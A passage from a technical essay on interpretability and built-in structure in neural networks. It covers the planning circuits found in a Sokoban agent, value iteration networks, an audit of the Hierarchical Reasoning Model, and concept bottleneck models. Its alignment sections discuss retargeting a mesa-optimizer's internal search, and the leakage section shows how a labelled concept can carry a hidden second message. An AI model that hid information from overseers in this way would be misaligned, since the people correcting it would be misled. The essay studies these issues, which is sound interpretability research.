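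DRC therefore has two useful pieces of structure before training starts. One is the grid layout. The memory holds a list of numbers for every square of the board, and the same weights update every square. The other is repetition, because the network runs its layers several times before each move. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs them three times. If i_t is the encoded picture, s_t the memory and f one pass through the layers, then

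s_t = f(f(f(s_(t−1), i_t), i_t), i_t).

The grid layout mattered a lot. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with a flat list of numbers, the network solved 74% of the test levels after a billion training steps, compared with 99% for DRC(3,3). Repeating the same layers mattered less than the grid layout. A version with nine different layers, each run once per move, learned more slowly at first but reached a score similar to DRC(3,3)'s, and did slightly better on a harder set of levels (94% against 91.5%). A single layer run nine times did worse than both.

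Guez and colleagues argued that the agent plans, citing three features of its behaviour. It generalised from training levels with four boxes to levels with seven, which it solved almost as often. It also learned well from a limited number of levels. Finally, the trained agent solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when it was made to stand still for up to ten steps at the start, which gave it more time to compute before moving. The flat-memory network did not improve when given the same extra steps.

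An ordinary search algorithm could still solve more of the hardest levels if it had enough time. The nine-layer network solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes of computation, while a tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% in 10 hours.

Many good rules of thumb could also produce this behaviour, so researchers had to look for a plan inside the network to tell the difference.

### Reading and changing the plan

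FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, trained its own DRC(3,3) for 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels, each a 10 by 10 grid with four boxes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes the network, which has 1.29 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the smallest GPT-2.

A linear probe trained on the 192 numbers that the memory holds for each square predicts which way the agent will next push a box from that square, if it pushes one from there at all. The probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. A person can draw the route each box will take by joining up these predictions.

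To test whether the agent uses this information, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the memory so that the probe would read a different direction, then checked whether the agent changed its move. This worked 49% of the time on average. Many of the failures were edits that would have trapped a box immediately. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without such a trap, the figure rose to 82.5%. The same tests on a probe for the agent's own walking direction gave only 7% and 21%, so the information read by that probe predicts the agent's steps but has little effect on them.

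Bush, Chung and colleagues reached the same main conclusion in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained a DRC agent for 250 million steps and, using similar probes, found that altering the plan in its memory steered its behaviour. Their tests used 200 simple handmade levels, while the FAR.AI tests used about 24,000 situations from standard difficult levels. The two groups trained different networks, but the studies weren't fully independent because Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both.

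The probe also shows that when the agent gets extra time, its plan becomes longer and more accurate with each pass, even though the picture of the board stays the same. Six thinking steps before the first move raised the success rate by 4.7%. The agent solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the agent pushed the first box in those levels onto a target about four steps too early.

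The agent also learned during training to give itself time to think. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly near the start of a level, even though every step carries a small penalty. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced circles with standing still for the same number of steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. The circles therefore seem to matter mainly because the agent computes during them.

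However, the 2024 study could not find a search algorithm, which the researchers defined as one that generates several plans, predicts how each would turn out, and chooses the best. They found no number in the network's memory that stood for the value of a plan. The thinking time a level needed also did not track the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. They concluded with low confidence that the network improves one plan without comparing alternatives.

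### How the network extends and abandons paths

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later revised that account by examining the network's memory channel by channel. A channel contains one number per square, so a person can draw it as a map of the board. The three layers have 96 channels in total, and 59 of them store parts of the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box to the right from there, which a person can see without using a probe.

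When the researchers wiped the stored contents of these 59 path channels at each step, the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 11%, and wiping 37 random path channels reduced it by 41%, so the difference doesn't come only from the number of channels. Editing the path channels for boxes and the agent changed the next move as intended 88% of the time, slightly above the best result with a probe.

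The convolution filters between these channels build the plan. Suppose a box stands on square 2 of a corridor and the target is square 6, so the agent must push the box right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. Filters that respond to the picture first activate the "box right" channel near the box and the target, say on squares 2 and 5. One set of filters then copies the activation one square to the right, from 2 to 3, and another copies it one square to the left, from 5 to 4, which completes the path. Taufeeque and colleagues call these filters plan extension kernels. Weaker ones pass the path from one direction's channel to another's, so a path usually turns only when it meets an obstacle.

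Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. The same extension kernels carry these numbers back along the path and erase its last few squares, which lets another route replace it. When the researchers forced the negative numbers at a wall to be positive in one level, the network drew its plan straight through the wall. In a repeat of the test on 512 levels, this change stopped the erasing in 85% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but in only 49% for channels that store moves in the next ten steps or so. The researchers suspect that negative numbers in the second kind of channel also serve other purposes.

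When two routes are equally good, both appear in the memory at first. At the point where they split, the channels for the two directions suppress each other until only one stays active. When the researchers deleted the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. The network therefore holds competing partial plans and chooses between them, which the 2024 study had not found.

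The agent usually chooses the shorter route because that route connects to the target first, not because it compares the total reward of two complete plans. Its training penalises every step, which should favour short routes, but the numbers in the path channels don't get smaller as a route gets longer. The researchers showed this by starting the memory with two partial routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The agent chose the longer one. When they gave the shorter route a head start of one square, the agent chose that one instead.

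The description is incomplete. The researchers could not label 21 of the channels, and they don't know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes its choice of plan for no apparent reason. The main findings seem stable, since four more networks trained from different random starting weights had similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed clear suppression between directions.

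### Editing the weights for larger levels

If the description is right, it should help people change what the network can do. The FAR.AI researchers tried this on levels larger than any in training.

Their first obstacle was the output stage, an ordinary fully connected network that accepts only a 10 by 10 grid. The convolutional part before it works on a board of any size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output stage, which has 0.8 million parameters, with a probe that has 135. The probe reads the next move from the memory at each square and combines the readings. It chose the same move as the original about 78% of the time on medium levels, which was enough to play. On a collection of human-designed levels, the modified agent solved 64 of the 484 that were larger than 10 squares in both directions and 221 of the 486 that fitted the original size.

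The modified agent still failed at some long but simple levels. For example, it could solve a zig-zag corridor in a grid of up to 15 by 15 squares but no larger, however long it had to think. Activations in the path channels faded as the path grew, so the network could not maintain a plan beyond 10 to 15 squares.

Suppose, for example, that each extension passes on 90% of the activation. Then 35% remains after 10 squares and only 4% after 30. Multiplying the filters by 1.2 raises the 90% to 108%, so the activation no longer fades. The network's nonlinear functions limit how large it can get.

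The researchers multiplied the filters that update the memory by 1.2, without any further training. The agent then solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares. It also solved a 40 by 40 version of a level that requires backtracking, where the unmodified weights had managed only the 20 by 20 version. (The main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but the appendix with the details gives 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

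This is good evidence that the researchers found a real mechanism, because they identified a cause of failure and fixed it with a single scaling factor. But the fix was less precise than the explanation, because it scaled all the filters that feed the memory update, and scaling only those of the path channels worked less well. Even the best setting failed on much larger levels, where the paths faded again.

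### A planner written in by hand

People had already written a planner into a network three years before DRC. Tamar and colleagues introduced it in *Value Iteration Networks* (2016). Value iteration is a standard way to find the best route when the rules are known. It gives every state s a value V(s), the reward an agent can expect from there if it acts well. It starts with all values at zero and repeats

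V(s) ← max_a [R(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows action a, R is the reward on the way, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. (If the outcome of an action is uncertain, the formula averages over the possible next states.)

As an example, an agent can step left or right along a corridor of five cells. Entering cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount is 0.9. The value of cell 5 stays at zero because no further reward follows.

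| Repeats | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first repeat, only cell 4 gets a value, which is 1, because it is next to the reward. In the second, cell 3 gets 0.9 × 1 because a step to the right leads to cell 4. The third and fourth repeats give values to cells 2 and 1 in the same way, and a fifth changes nothing. The agent then moves to the neighbour with the higher value until it reaches cell 4, where it moves right to the reward. After only two repeats, cells 1 and 2 still have a value of zero, so an agent in cell 1 has no reason to move.

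Each repeat performs the same calculation in every cell using only the neighbouring cells, which is what a convolution does. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) writes the update for a two-dimensional map as

Q_a(s) = Σ_δ (P^R_(a,δ) R(s+δ) + P^V_(a,δ) V(s+δ)), and then V(s) = max_a Q_a(s),

where δ runs over the cells in a small window. In the corridor, the filters for "step right" put a weight of 1 on the reward to the right and 0.9 on the value to the right, and zero everywhere else. A value iteration network, or VIN, fixes this form as a hard prior and repeats it K times. Training fills in the filters, which serve as the world model, and a separate network that turns the picture into a map of rewards.

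The reward map is close to the goal slot in the original proposal. Moving the reward from cell 5 to cell 1 reverses the values, and the same filters then lead the agent left. However, training also produces the reward map, so someone has to check that its high points are the places the agent is supposed to reach.

Guez and colleagues tested VINs and DRC on Sokoban and on finding a path through a 32 by 32 grid with obstacles. They also tested two more designs with built-in planning. I2A simulates possible futures with a learned model, and ATreeC arranges part of its network as a search tree. The figures show the percentage of levels solved after a given number of training steps.

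| Network | Grid, 1 million | Grid, 10 million | Sokoban, 20 million | Sokoban, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 30 | 99 | 80 | 99 |
| VIN | 80 | 97 | 12 | 56 |
| Plain convolutional network | 3 | 90 | 25 | 92 |
| ResNet | not given | not given | 14 | 96 |
| I2A | not given | not given | 21 | 84 |
| ATreeC | not given | not given | 1 | 57 |

On the grid, the VIN learned much faster than DRC at first but ended slightly behind. Its built-in assumption suits this task almost perfectly, since only the agent's position changes. In Sokoban, a square's value also depends on where all the boxes are. Even in an empty 8 by 8 room, four boxes and one player can be arranged in about 38 million ways, while the VIN's map has one number per square for each action. Guez and colleagues gave the VIN an extra encoder and an attention module for Sokoban, but it still did far worse than a plain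 convolutional network.

The comparison isn't matched, because the VIN has many fewer parameters than DRC and DRC's designers ran the comparison. But the difference in size would not easily explain why the VIN leads early in one task and trails badly in the other. How well the VIN's built-in assumption fits each task explains both results.

VINs also have trouble with long routes. On a 32 by 32 grid, a trip between opposite corners takes 62 moves if the agent can't move diagonally, so the update has to be repeated about that many times for values to cross the map. *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022) explains that ordinary training has to store every intermediate map to calculate the gradient. Its method instead calculates the gradient from the equation that the values satisfy once they stop changing. This removes the need to store every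 map, so the planner can be much deeper for the same memory.

Other researchers changed how the VIN plans. *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (2017) calls the original VIN impractical for planning over long distances, and plans on a coarse map before refining the result on finer ones. In *Value Propagation Networks* (2018), Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues changed the update. They designed planning modules with few parameters that learn by reinforcement learning and also work on maps larger than those in training. They tested the modules in mazes and in a navigation task from the video game StarCraft.

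A VIN can also learn a bad plan. Its filters are the same in every cell, so they can't represent a wall blocking a particular move in a particular place, and the network has to represent the wall as a place with a low reward instead. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* reports that a trained VIN often got stuck at a spot where every neighbour had a lower value. A person can see where this happens by printing the map of values, whereas finding the corresponding maps in DRC meant inspecting 96 channels by hand.

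Like value iteration, DRC's learned algorithm spreads information one square at a time, using the same filters everywhere. But it works from both ends of the route, so it needs fewer repeats to connect them, and it stores pushes instead of values. DRC learned these differences in training, so its designers didn't have to guess that they would suit Sokoban better.

### Retargeting the search

The idea of retargeting a trained network's search comes from *Just Retarget the Search* (2022) by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. Wentworth argued that good enough interpretability tools would let people skip the complications in many AI safety plans, which treat such tools only as a helpful addition. People could instead find the AI's internal search, find its concept of what they want it to pursue, and connect the two.

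The proposal assumes that the AI has a usable internal concept of the right target, which relies on some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis. It also assumes that the AI has developed a general-purpose search that takes a goal as an input, so that changing the input changes what the search looks for. Wentworth also expected some practical difficulties. People might have to express the target in the AI's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and they might have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, before a badly aimed search became powerful.

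Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted the second assumption. In a comment on the proposal, he wrote that the systems people care about will probably not run a retargetable search. He also preferred methods that still give some benefit when interpretability tools are mediocre. For instance, noticing that a model's internal activity relates to pathogens could help a human overseer even if nobody can locate the model's search. Retargeting requires locating the search.

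The experiment *Searching for Goals* gives Shah's objection some support. It tested a toy agent for redirectable goals and found reflexes that people could partly redirect, but no long-range planning that they could redirect. This is only weak evidence about larger systems, since a toy agent may have little need to plan far ahead.

The Sokoban network plans far ahead, and Taufeeque and colleagues present it as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues an objective by internal reasoning. They say it has plans, parts of a transition model and a learned value function. In their ICLR 2026 slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they call the value function "sort of a value function". This description is closer to the evidence, because the numbers in the path channels determine which route the network chooses but aren't estimates of the reward a route will bring.

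Retargeting depends more on where the network represents its goal. In one sense the goal is an input, because the network plans towards wherever the targets are in the picture, but this only lets a person change where the boxes should go. The preference for short routes comes from how quickly the extension kernels fill in squares, so a person couldn't make the agent prefer long ones by changing a single number. The targets also affect several parts of the network. They start the backward half of a path, stop paths from running too far, and appear in separate channels that record where objects are.

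A direct test of retargeting would hide the real targets from these parts of the network, insert a false target on an empty square, and see whether the agent delivers a box there. The FAR.AI experiments come close, since they changed individual moves and inserted partial routes. They show that people can edit the plan, but editing the goal is harder. In many cases, when the 2024 researchers stopped enforcing a bad plan, the agent worked out a better one and followed it, so its goal had evidently not changed.

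### Building the recovered algorithm into a new network

Taufeeque and colleagues edited the weights of an already trained network. They do not report writing the recovered algorithm into a new network and training it, which would be the most direct test of copying a learned planner.

The test could use a structured initialisation. An engineer would set up channels for the four directions, write in extension kernels and suppression between directions, and leave the remaining weights random. The kernels would have to be written from the published description, much as Trockman and Kolter wrote a formula for the attention patterns they had seen, because copying the trained weights would only reproduce the old network. A second DRC of the same size would start with the usual random weights. If the structured network played badly, that would help show what the description leaves out.

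Starting with the basic mechanism might save little training. Taufeeque and colleagues examined weights saved during training and found that the suppression between directions was fully present after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the total. Most of the benefit from thinking time appeared within 70 million steps. In the original DeepMind experiments, DRC solved 80% of test levels after 20 million steps but took up to a billion to reach 99%. A network given the basic mechanism might therefore skip the quick part of training but still need the slow part, when the same connections grow stronger and the agent learns to handle difficult levels. A larger saving would require building in good strengths for those connections as well as their pattern.

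The DRC architecture itself may be more useful to copy. Its grid-shaped memory greatly increased the number of Sokoban levels solved, and the network learned a planner during training that nobody had programmed into it. A network with a different layout might learn a different algorithm, and the FAR.AI researchers examined the DRC only in Sokoban.

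## A two-level reasoning network and the audit of its design

The Sokoban network learned to plan without a built-in planner. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network for solving puzzles, has two modules, which *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes as a slow one for "abstract planning" and a fast one for "detailed computations". The design is based on the idea that slow, higher areas of the brain guide faster, lower ones. In later tests, dividing the network this way added little to its scores.

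Both modules are four-layer transformers of the same design. Before training, they differ only in their connections and in when they update. The hard prior is therefore the update schedule, and the network has to learn any planning during training.

### One pass through the network

HRM receives the whole puzzle at once, for instance as the 81 cells of a Sudoku, and turns it into vectors x. It keeps a fast state z_L and a slow state z_H, each with one vector per cell. In the inner loop, it runs

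z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) twice, and then z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) once,

and then repeats the cycle. The order of updates is fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow. An output layer then reads a complete answer from z_H.

A network that repeats one operation tends to settle, after which further repeats change very little. Wang and colleagues intended each slow update to give the fast module a new starting point just as it settles, so that the module's further steps remain useful.

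The outer loop runs this pass, called a segment, up to 16 times. Each segment starts from the previous one's final states, so the network can revise its answer. A segment makes six updates of four layers each, so 16 segments apply 384 layers, although the network stores weights for only eight.

During training, HRM compares its answer with the correct solution after every segment and adjusts the weights immediately. The gradient doesn't reach back into earlier segments, and within a segment it covers only the last fast update and the last slow one. This saves memory, and Wang and colleagues justify it with mathematics that holds only if the network's states have settled. Even then, the gradient can be inaccurate. Suppose the state is a single number z, updated by z ← θ + 0.5z. Repeating the update brings z to 2θ, so raising θ by 1 raises the settled state by 2. The gradient of the last update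 alone treats the old z as fixed and gives 1, which has the right sign but the wrong size. In a large network, the gradient's direction can be wrong too.

The halting rule uses two estimates, "halt" and "continue", which the network computes from the slow state. Training pushes "halt" towards 1 if the current answer is completely correct and towards 0 otherwise. It pushes "continue" towards the larger of the two estimates after the next segment, so "continue" estimates whether going on will lead to a correct answer. Training moves to a new puzzle when "halt" exceeds "continue", though it sometimes requires a random minimum number of segments first. The average Sudoku took fewer than two segments in training, but HRM ran all 16 segments in the final tests.

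### The published results

HRM has 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 examples for each benchmark, plus altered copies of them for Sudoku and ARC. It solved 55.0% of the very hard puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme and found the shortest route in 74.5% of the 30-by-30 mazes in Maze-Hard. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has two attempts to infer the rule that connects the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3% on this benchmark, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model. General-purpose models reached about 98% in 2026, in tests that ARC Prize verified, so HRM's score now matters only as evidence about its design.

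The abstract also claims nearly perfect performance on complex Sudokus just after mentioning the 1,000 training samples, but that result came from a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

Wang and colleagues compared HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size that predicted the answer directly. The transformer scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 and solved none of the hard Sudokus or mazes when trained on the small data sets. But HRM added both the two-level design and the repeated refinement, so this comparison can't show which of them helped.

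They also looked for a resemblance to the brain, using the participation ratio,

(Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²,

where λ_i is how much the network's activity varies along direction i. If activity varies equally along k directions and not at all along others, the ratio is k. After training it was about 90 for the slow state and 30 for the fast one, while in an untrained network both were near 41. The mouse cortex shows a similar difference between higher and lower areas. Wang and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and it doesn't establish that the slow module plans.

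### What the audit found

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC benchmarks, tested HRM on tasks it keeps hidden from developers. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025, reports that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 score was down from 41% on the public tasks, by ARC Prize's figures. This drop was larger than usual, but the hidden and public tasks may differ in difficulty. A model that had merely overfitted the public tasks might have scored 10% or less on the hidden ones, so HRM's performance on ARC-AGI-1 was genuine, and impressive for such a small network.

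The auditors then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of about 27 million parameters and kept the rest of the system. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. The two tied with one segment, and HRM led with more, although its lead narrowed as the number of segments grew further. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of its lead.

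Repeated refinement mattered much more. Compared with training on one segment, training with up to two raised accuracy by 13 points, and training with up to eight doubled it. According to a later paper's summary of the audit, refinement raised HRM from 19% to 39%, while an ordinary transformer with the same refinement reached 35.7%. Since the two networks tied at one segment, the transformer gained about 17 points without the two-level design, compared with HRM's 20.

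Most of the outer loop's benefit on ARC came from training the network to give better first answers. A model trained with up to 16 segments scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single segment, even when both ran only one segment in the test.

HRM's training data also explain much of its score. When HRM solves a task, it receives only the new grid and an identifier for the task, not the task's example pairs, so it has to learn during training which rule belongs to each identifier. The training data therefore included the example pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks, though not the test answers. Wang and colleagues had also trained HRM on 560 other tasks. When the auditors left these out, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of it came from learning the evaluation tasks.

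This makes the comparison with language models unequal, because they read a task's examples in the prompt and can attempt tasks they have never trained on, while HRM can't attempt a task with a new identifier. Its designers told the auditors that showing the model the examples directly had worked well on larger ARC-like data sets, but that identifiers worked much better with so little data. The auditors did not test this explanation.

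Altered copies of the tasks also mattered. HRM trained on up to 1,000 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of each task, then solved many versions and chose an answer by vote. Using 300 copies worked nearly as well, and even 30 came within 4% of the best performance. The copies helped more in training than in the vote.

A system can therefore succeed even if the structure it is named for contributes little. The original baseline lacked the outer loop, so the loop's effect was attributed to the hierarchy. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, made the same point more simply by removing the slow module. An eight-layer fast module alone performed about as well as HRM.

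### The Tiny Recursive Model

If the hierarchy isn't needed, a simpler network should be able to do the same job. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built one at Samsung's AI lab in Montreal and called it the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It has a single network f with two layers, and runs

z ← f(x + y + z) six times, and then y ← f(y + z) once.

It runs this cycle three times per segment and keeps HRM's outer loop. y corresponds to HRM's slow state and z to its fast one, but Jolicoeur-Martineau more plainly interprets y as the current answer, since the output layer can turn it into a filled-in grid, and z as scratch work that helps improve it. One network can perform both updates because the presence or absence of x indicates which one it is performing.

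TRM also computes the gradient through all seven updates in the last cycle, so it doesn't need to assume that the states have settled. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM runs only four updates before making that assumption, and that in Wang and colleagues' own plots the states were still changing even after many more updates.

| Network | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
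|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, direct prediction | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 to 19 million | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

TRM with attention beat HRM on all four benchmarks with about a quarter of the parameters. The version without attention combines the cells through a fully connected layer. This design suits small grids of fixed size, but it failed completely on mazes. The TRM paper won first place in the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards.

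Jolicoeur-Martineau also published the kind of ablations that the HRM paper lacked. These are for Sudoku-Extreme:

| Version of TRM | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full design | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for y and z | 82.4% |
| Four layers, with fewer repeats | 79.5% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| Gradient through the last two updates only | 56.5% |

Shortening the gradient lowered TRM's accuracy the most, almost to HRM's 55.0%. This training shortcut apparently hurt HRM far more than any feature of its hierarchy helped. Giving y and z separate networks, as in HRM, doubled the parameters and lowered accuracy. Accuracy also fell with a single state, which is harder to reconcile with the audit because it suggests that keeping two states helps, even if "planning" is the wrong name for what one of them does.

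### What the two states contain

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained a transformer with one state and repeated refinement on the same Sudokus as HRM. The best version of this transformer solved 51.4% of 500 test puzzles, slightly more than HRM did. However, they chose that version by its score on those same puzzles, and two more epochs of training cut the score to 25.4%, so the result shows at most that the two models perform about equally. Transformers without refinement solved almost none of the puzzles.

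They then moved states from one puzzle to another in the released HRM. On Sudoku, importing the slow state from another puzzle at an early segment reduced the share of correct cells by about 61 points and moved the answer towards the other puzzle's solution. Importing the fast state reduced it by only 2 points. This supports Jolicoeur-Martineau's reading of the slow state as the current answer.

On mazes, by contrast, importing the fast state reduced the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth segment onwards, while importing the slow state made little difference until the last segment. The partly worked-out route was therefore mostly in the fast state. Finding a route is the benchmark task most like planning, so anyone who trusted the module's label would have looked for the plan in the slow state instead.

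A second test also contradicts the labels. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) disturbed the state at one position and tracked how far the change spread. In both HRM and TRM, on Sudoku, mazes and ARC, changes in the slow module stayed at least as local as changes in the fast module. They would be expected to spread widely if the slow module handled the puzzle as a whole.

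Rodrigues and Kang used probes to read some quantities from HRM, such as whether a digit broke a Sudoku rule (about 88% accuracy). Removing the directions the probes found did no more harm than removing random ones. Another probe judged whether each cell was correct and was right about 83% of the time, but always answering "correct" would do nearly as well, because HRM fills in about 82% of cells correctly.

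They suggest that the hierarchy is still useful for interpretability, because researchers can intervene on the two states separately. That is an advantage over a single state, but for every new task researchers still have to find out what each state does.

Ren and Liu (2026) argue in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM works more by guessing than by step-by-step reasoning. They treat each segment as a single step, so their analysis doesn't separate the two modules. Augmenting HRM and voting over many attempts raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 54.5% to 96.9%.

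### Keeping two speeds without two modules

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, help to explain why removing TRM's second state hurt. Their network, STRM, has one state s, and updates each of its numbers by

s_d ← (1 − a_d) s_d + a_d o_d,

where o_d is the network's latest output. With a_d = 1 the new output replaces the old number entirely, while with a_d = 1/49, the slowest rate, the number averages over many updates. The rates run smoothly from fast to slow, and the output layer reads only the slower half.

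With the same number of parameters and the same compute as TRM, STRM solved 92.1% of Sudoku-Extreme at its best checkpoint, against 88.3% for a carefully tuned TRM. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 50.0%, compared with TRM's published 44.6%. The Sudoku ablations, which use the final weights, test the effect of the slow numbers. The full design scored 91.2%, which fell to 81.9% when every number had the same intermediate rate. Without any averaging, the network solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles.

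The slow part of the state therefore seems to prevent the network from memorising its training puzzles. Wang and colleagues were partly right, because updating at different speeds helps. But the benefit doesn't depend on having separate modules or on one of them planning.

Glass and colleagues also found an error in TRM's maze data. The code rotated and reflected each maze together with its shortest route. Many mazes have several shortest routes, and the rule for choosing one would often have picked a different route in the altered maze. With corrected data, TRM's best accuracy rose from the published 85.3% to 94.5%. This 9-point gain is nearly as large as the 11-point gap between TRM and HRM on this benchmark.

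In November 2025, three months after the audit, Fortune (2025) reported that HRM's developers still believed the design could surpass transformers entirely. HRM-Text, a version for language, keeps the slow and fast modules, and *Mimir* (2026) uses it in a model with 1.38 billion parameters, not counting its token vectors. The puzzle experiments can't show whether separating the modules helps with language, since a language model trains on far more varied data and has less opportunity to memorise it.

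## Concept bottlenecks and whether labelled parts mean what they say

HRM's designers described one of its modules as a planner, but nothing in training required that module to plan. Labels in concept bottleneck models are more likely to be accurate, because people train each labelled part on examples of the concept it is named after. The concepts are also familiar, such as "bone spur" or "black wings", so researchers can check each part's output against the correct answer.

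### From image to concepts to answer

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the input and then predicts the answer from that list alone:

ĉ = g(x), and then ŷ = f(ĉ).

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term, but classifiers that worked from lists of attributes date back to at least 2009. Networks trained straight from input to answer soon became more accurate, and Koh and colleagues wanted to know whether concept-based classifiers built with modern networks could match them. One of their tasks was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had scored, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify photographed birds from among 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

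The bottleneck is a hard prior, since f has no access to the image. But only the training examples tie each number in ĉ to its label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the true concepts and, separately, teaches f to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- Sequential training teaches g first, then trains f on g's predictions.
- Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise L_answer + λL_concepts, where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

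| Network | X-rays, typical error in grade | Birds, share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard, concepts as an extra output | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on X-rays and lowered it by a few points on birds. The network in the last row is a useful control because it learned from the same concept labels but did not have to base its answer on the predicted concepts. It did best on birds and achieved most of the improvement on X-rays, so the X-ray improvement came mainly from the extra labels.

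The extra labels also explain why the sequential network needed fewer examples on X-rays. It did about as well with 25% of the examples as the standard network did with all of them, but each of its examples had eleven labels instead of one, so it used 2.75 times as many labels in total. This can still be worthwhile in medicine, where a new X-ray costs more than another label on an existing one. There was no comparable saving in examples on birds.

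Koh and colleagues also analysed a linear version of the problem, with k concepts, d input numbers, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the answer. With plenty of data, the bottleneck model's excess error, divided by the standard model's, is at most

((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and concepts a tenth as noisy as the answer, this is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1, or one tenth. As in the two-weight network, the advantage doesn't fade with more data, but it relies on a correct assumption, here that the concepts contain everything the answer depends on.

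### Correcting a concept by hand

If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a blemish for a bone spur, she can overwrite the predicted value for that concept and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true values from the data set. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error on X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. These results are optimistic because the simulated person never makes a wrong correction.

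The training method affected the benefit of correcting concepts more than it affected accuracy. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent network did best, since its f had been trained on true concepts. A joint network with λ = 0.01 on X-rays got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues replaced its predicted concept values with the true ones, so its predicted values did not represent the concepts they were labelled with.

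The attributes were still easier to read from the labelled layer than from an ordinary network. Linear probes on the standard bird network got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck networks.

### How one number can carry a second message

Suppose a network has to distinguish two equally common ant species, and half the ants in each species have wings. The only concept in its bottleneck is "has wings", which gives no information about the species. In photos too blurred to show whether the ant has wings, the best value for the concept is 0.5.

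Joint training can do better by giving 0.51 to blurred ants of species A and 0.49 to those of species B. The average concept loss for these photos rises from 0.6931 to 0.6933. If f computes

P(species A) = σ(1000(ĉ − 0.5)),

then 0.51 becomes 99.995% and 0.49 becomes 0.005%, so the loss on the answer falls from 0.693 to almost zero. A person who reads 0.51 or 0.49 sees an uncertain judgement about wings, while f gets the species.

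This also stops manual corrections from working. If someone finds a sharper photo and sets "has wings" to 1, f predicts species A with near certainty, regardless of the ant's true species.

Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form of it as

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),

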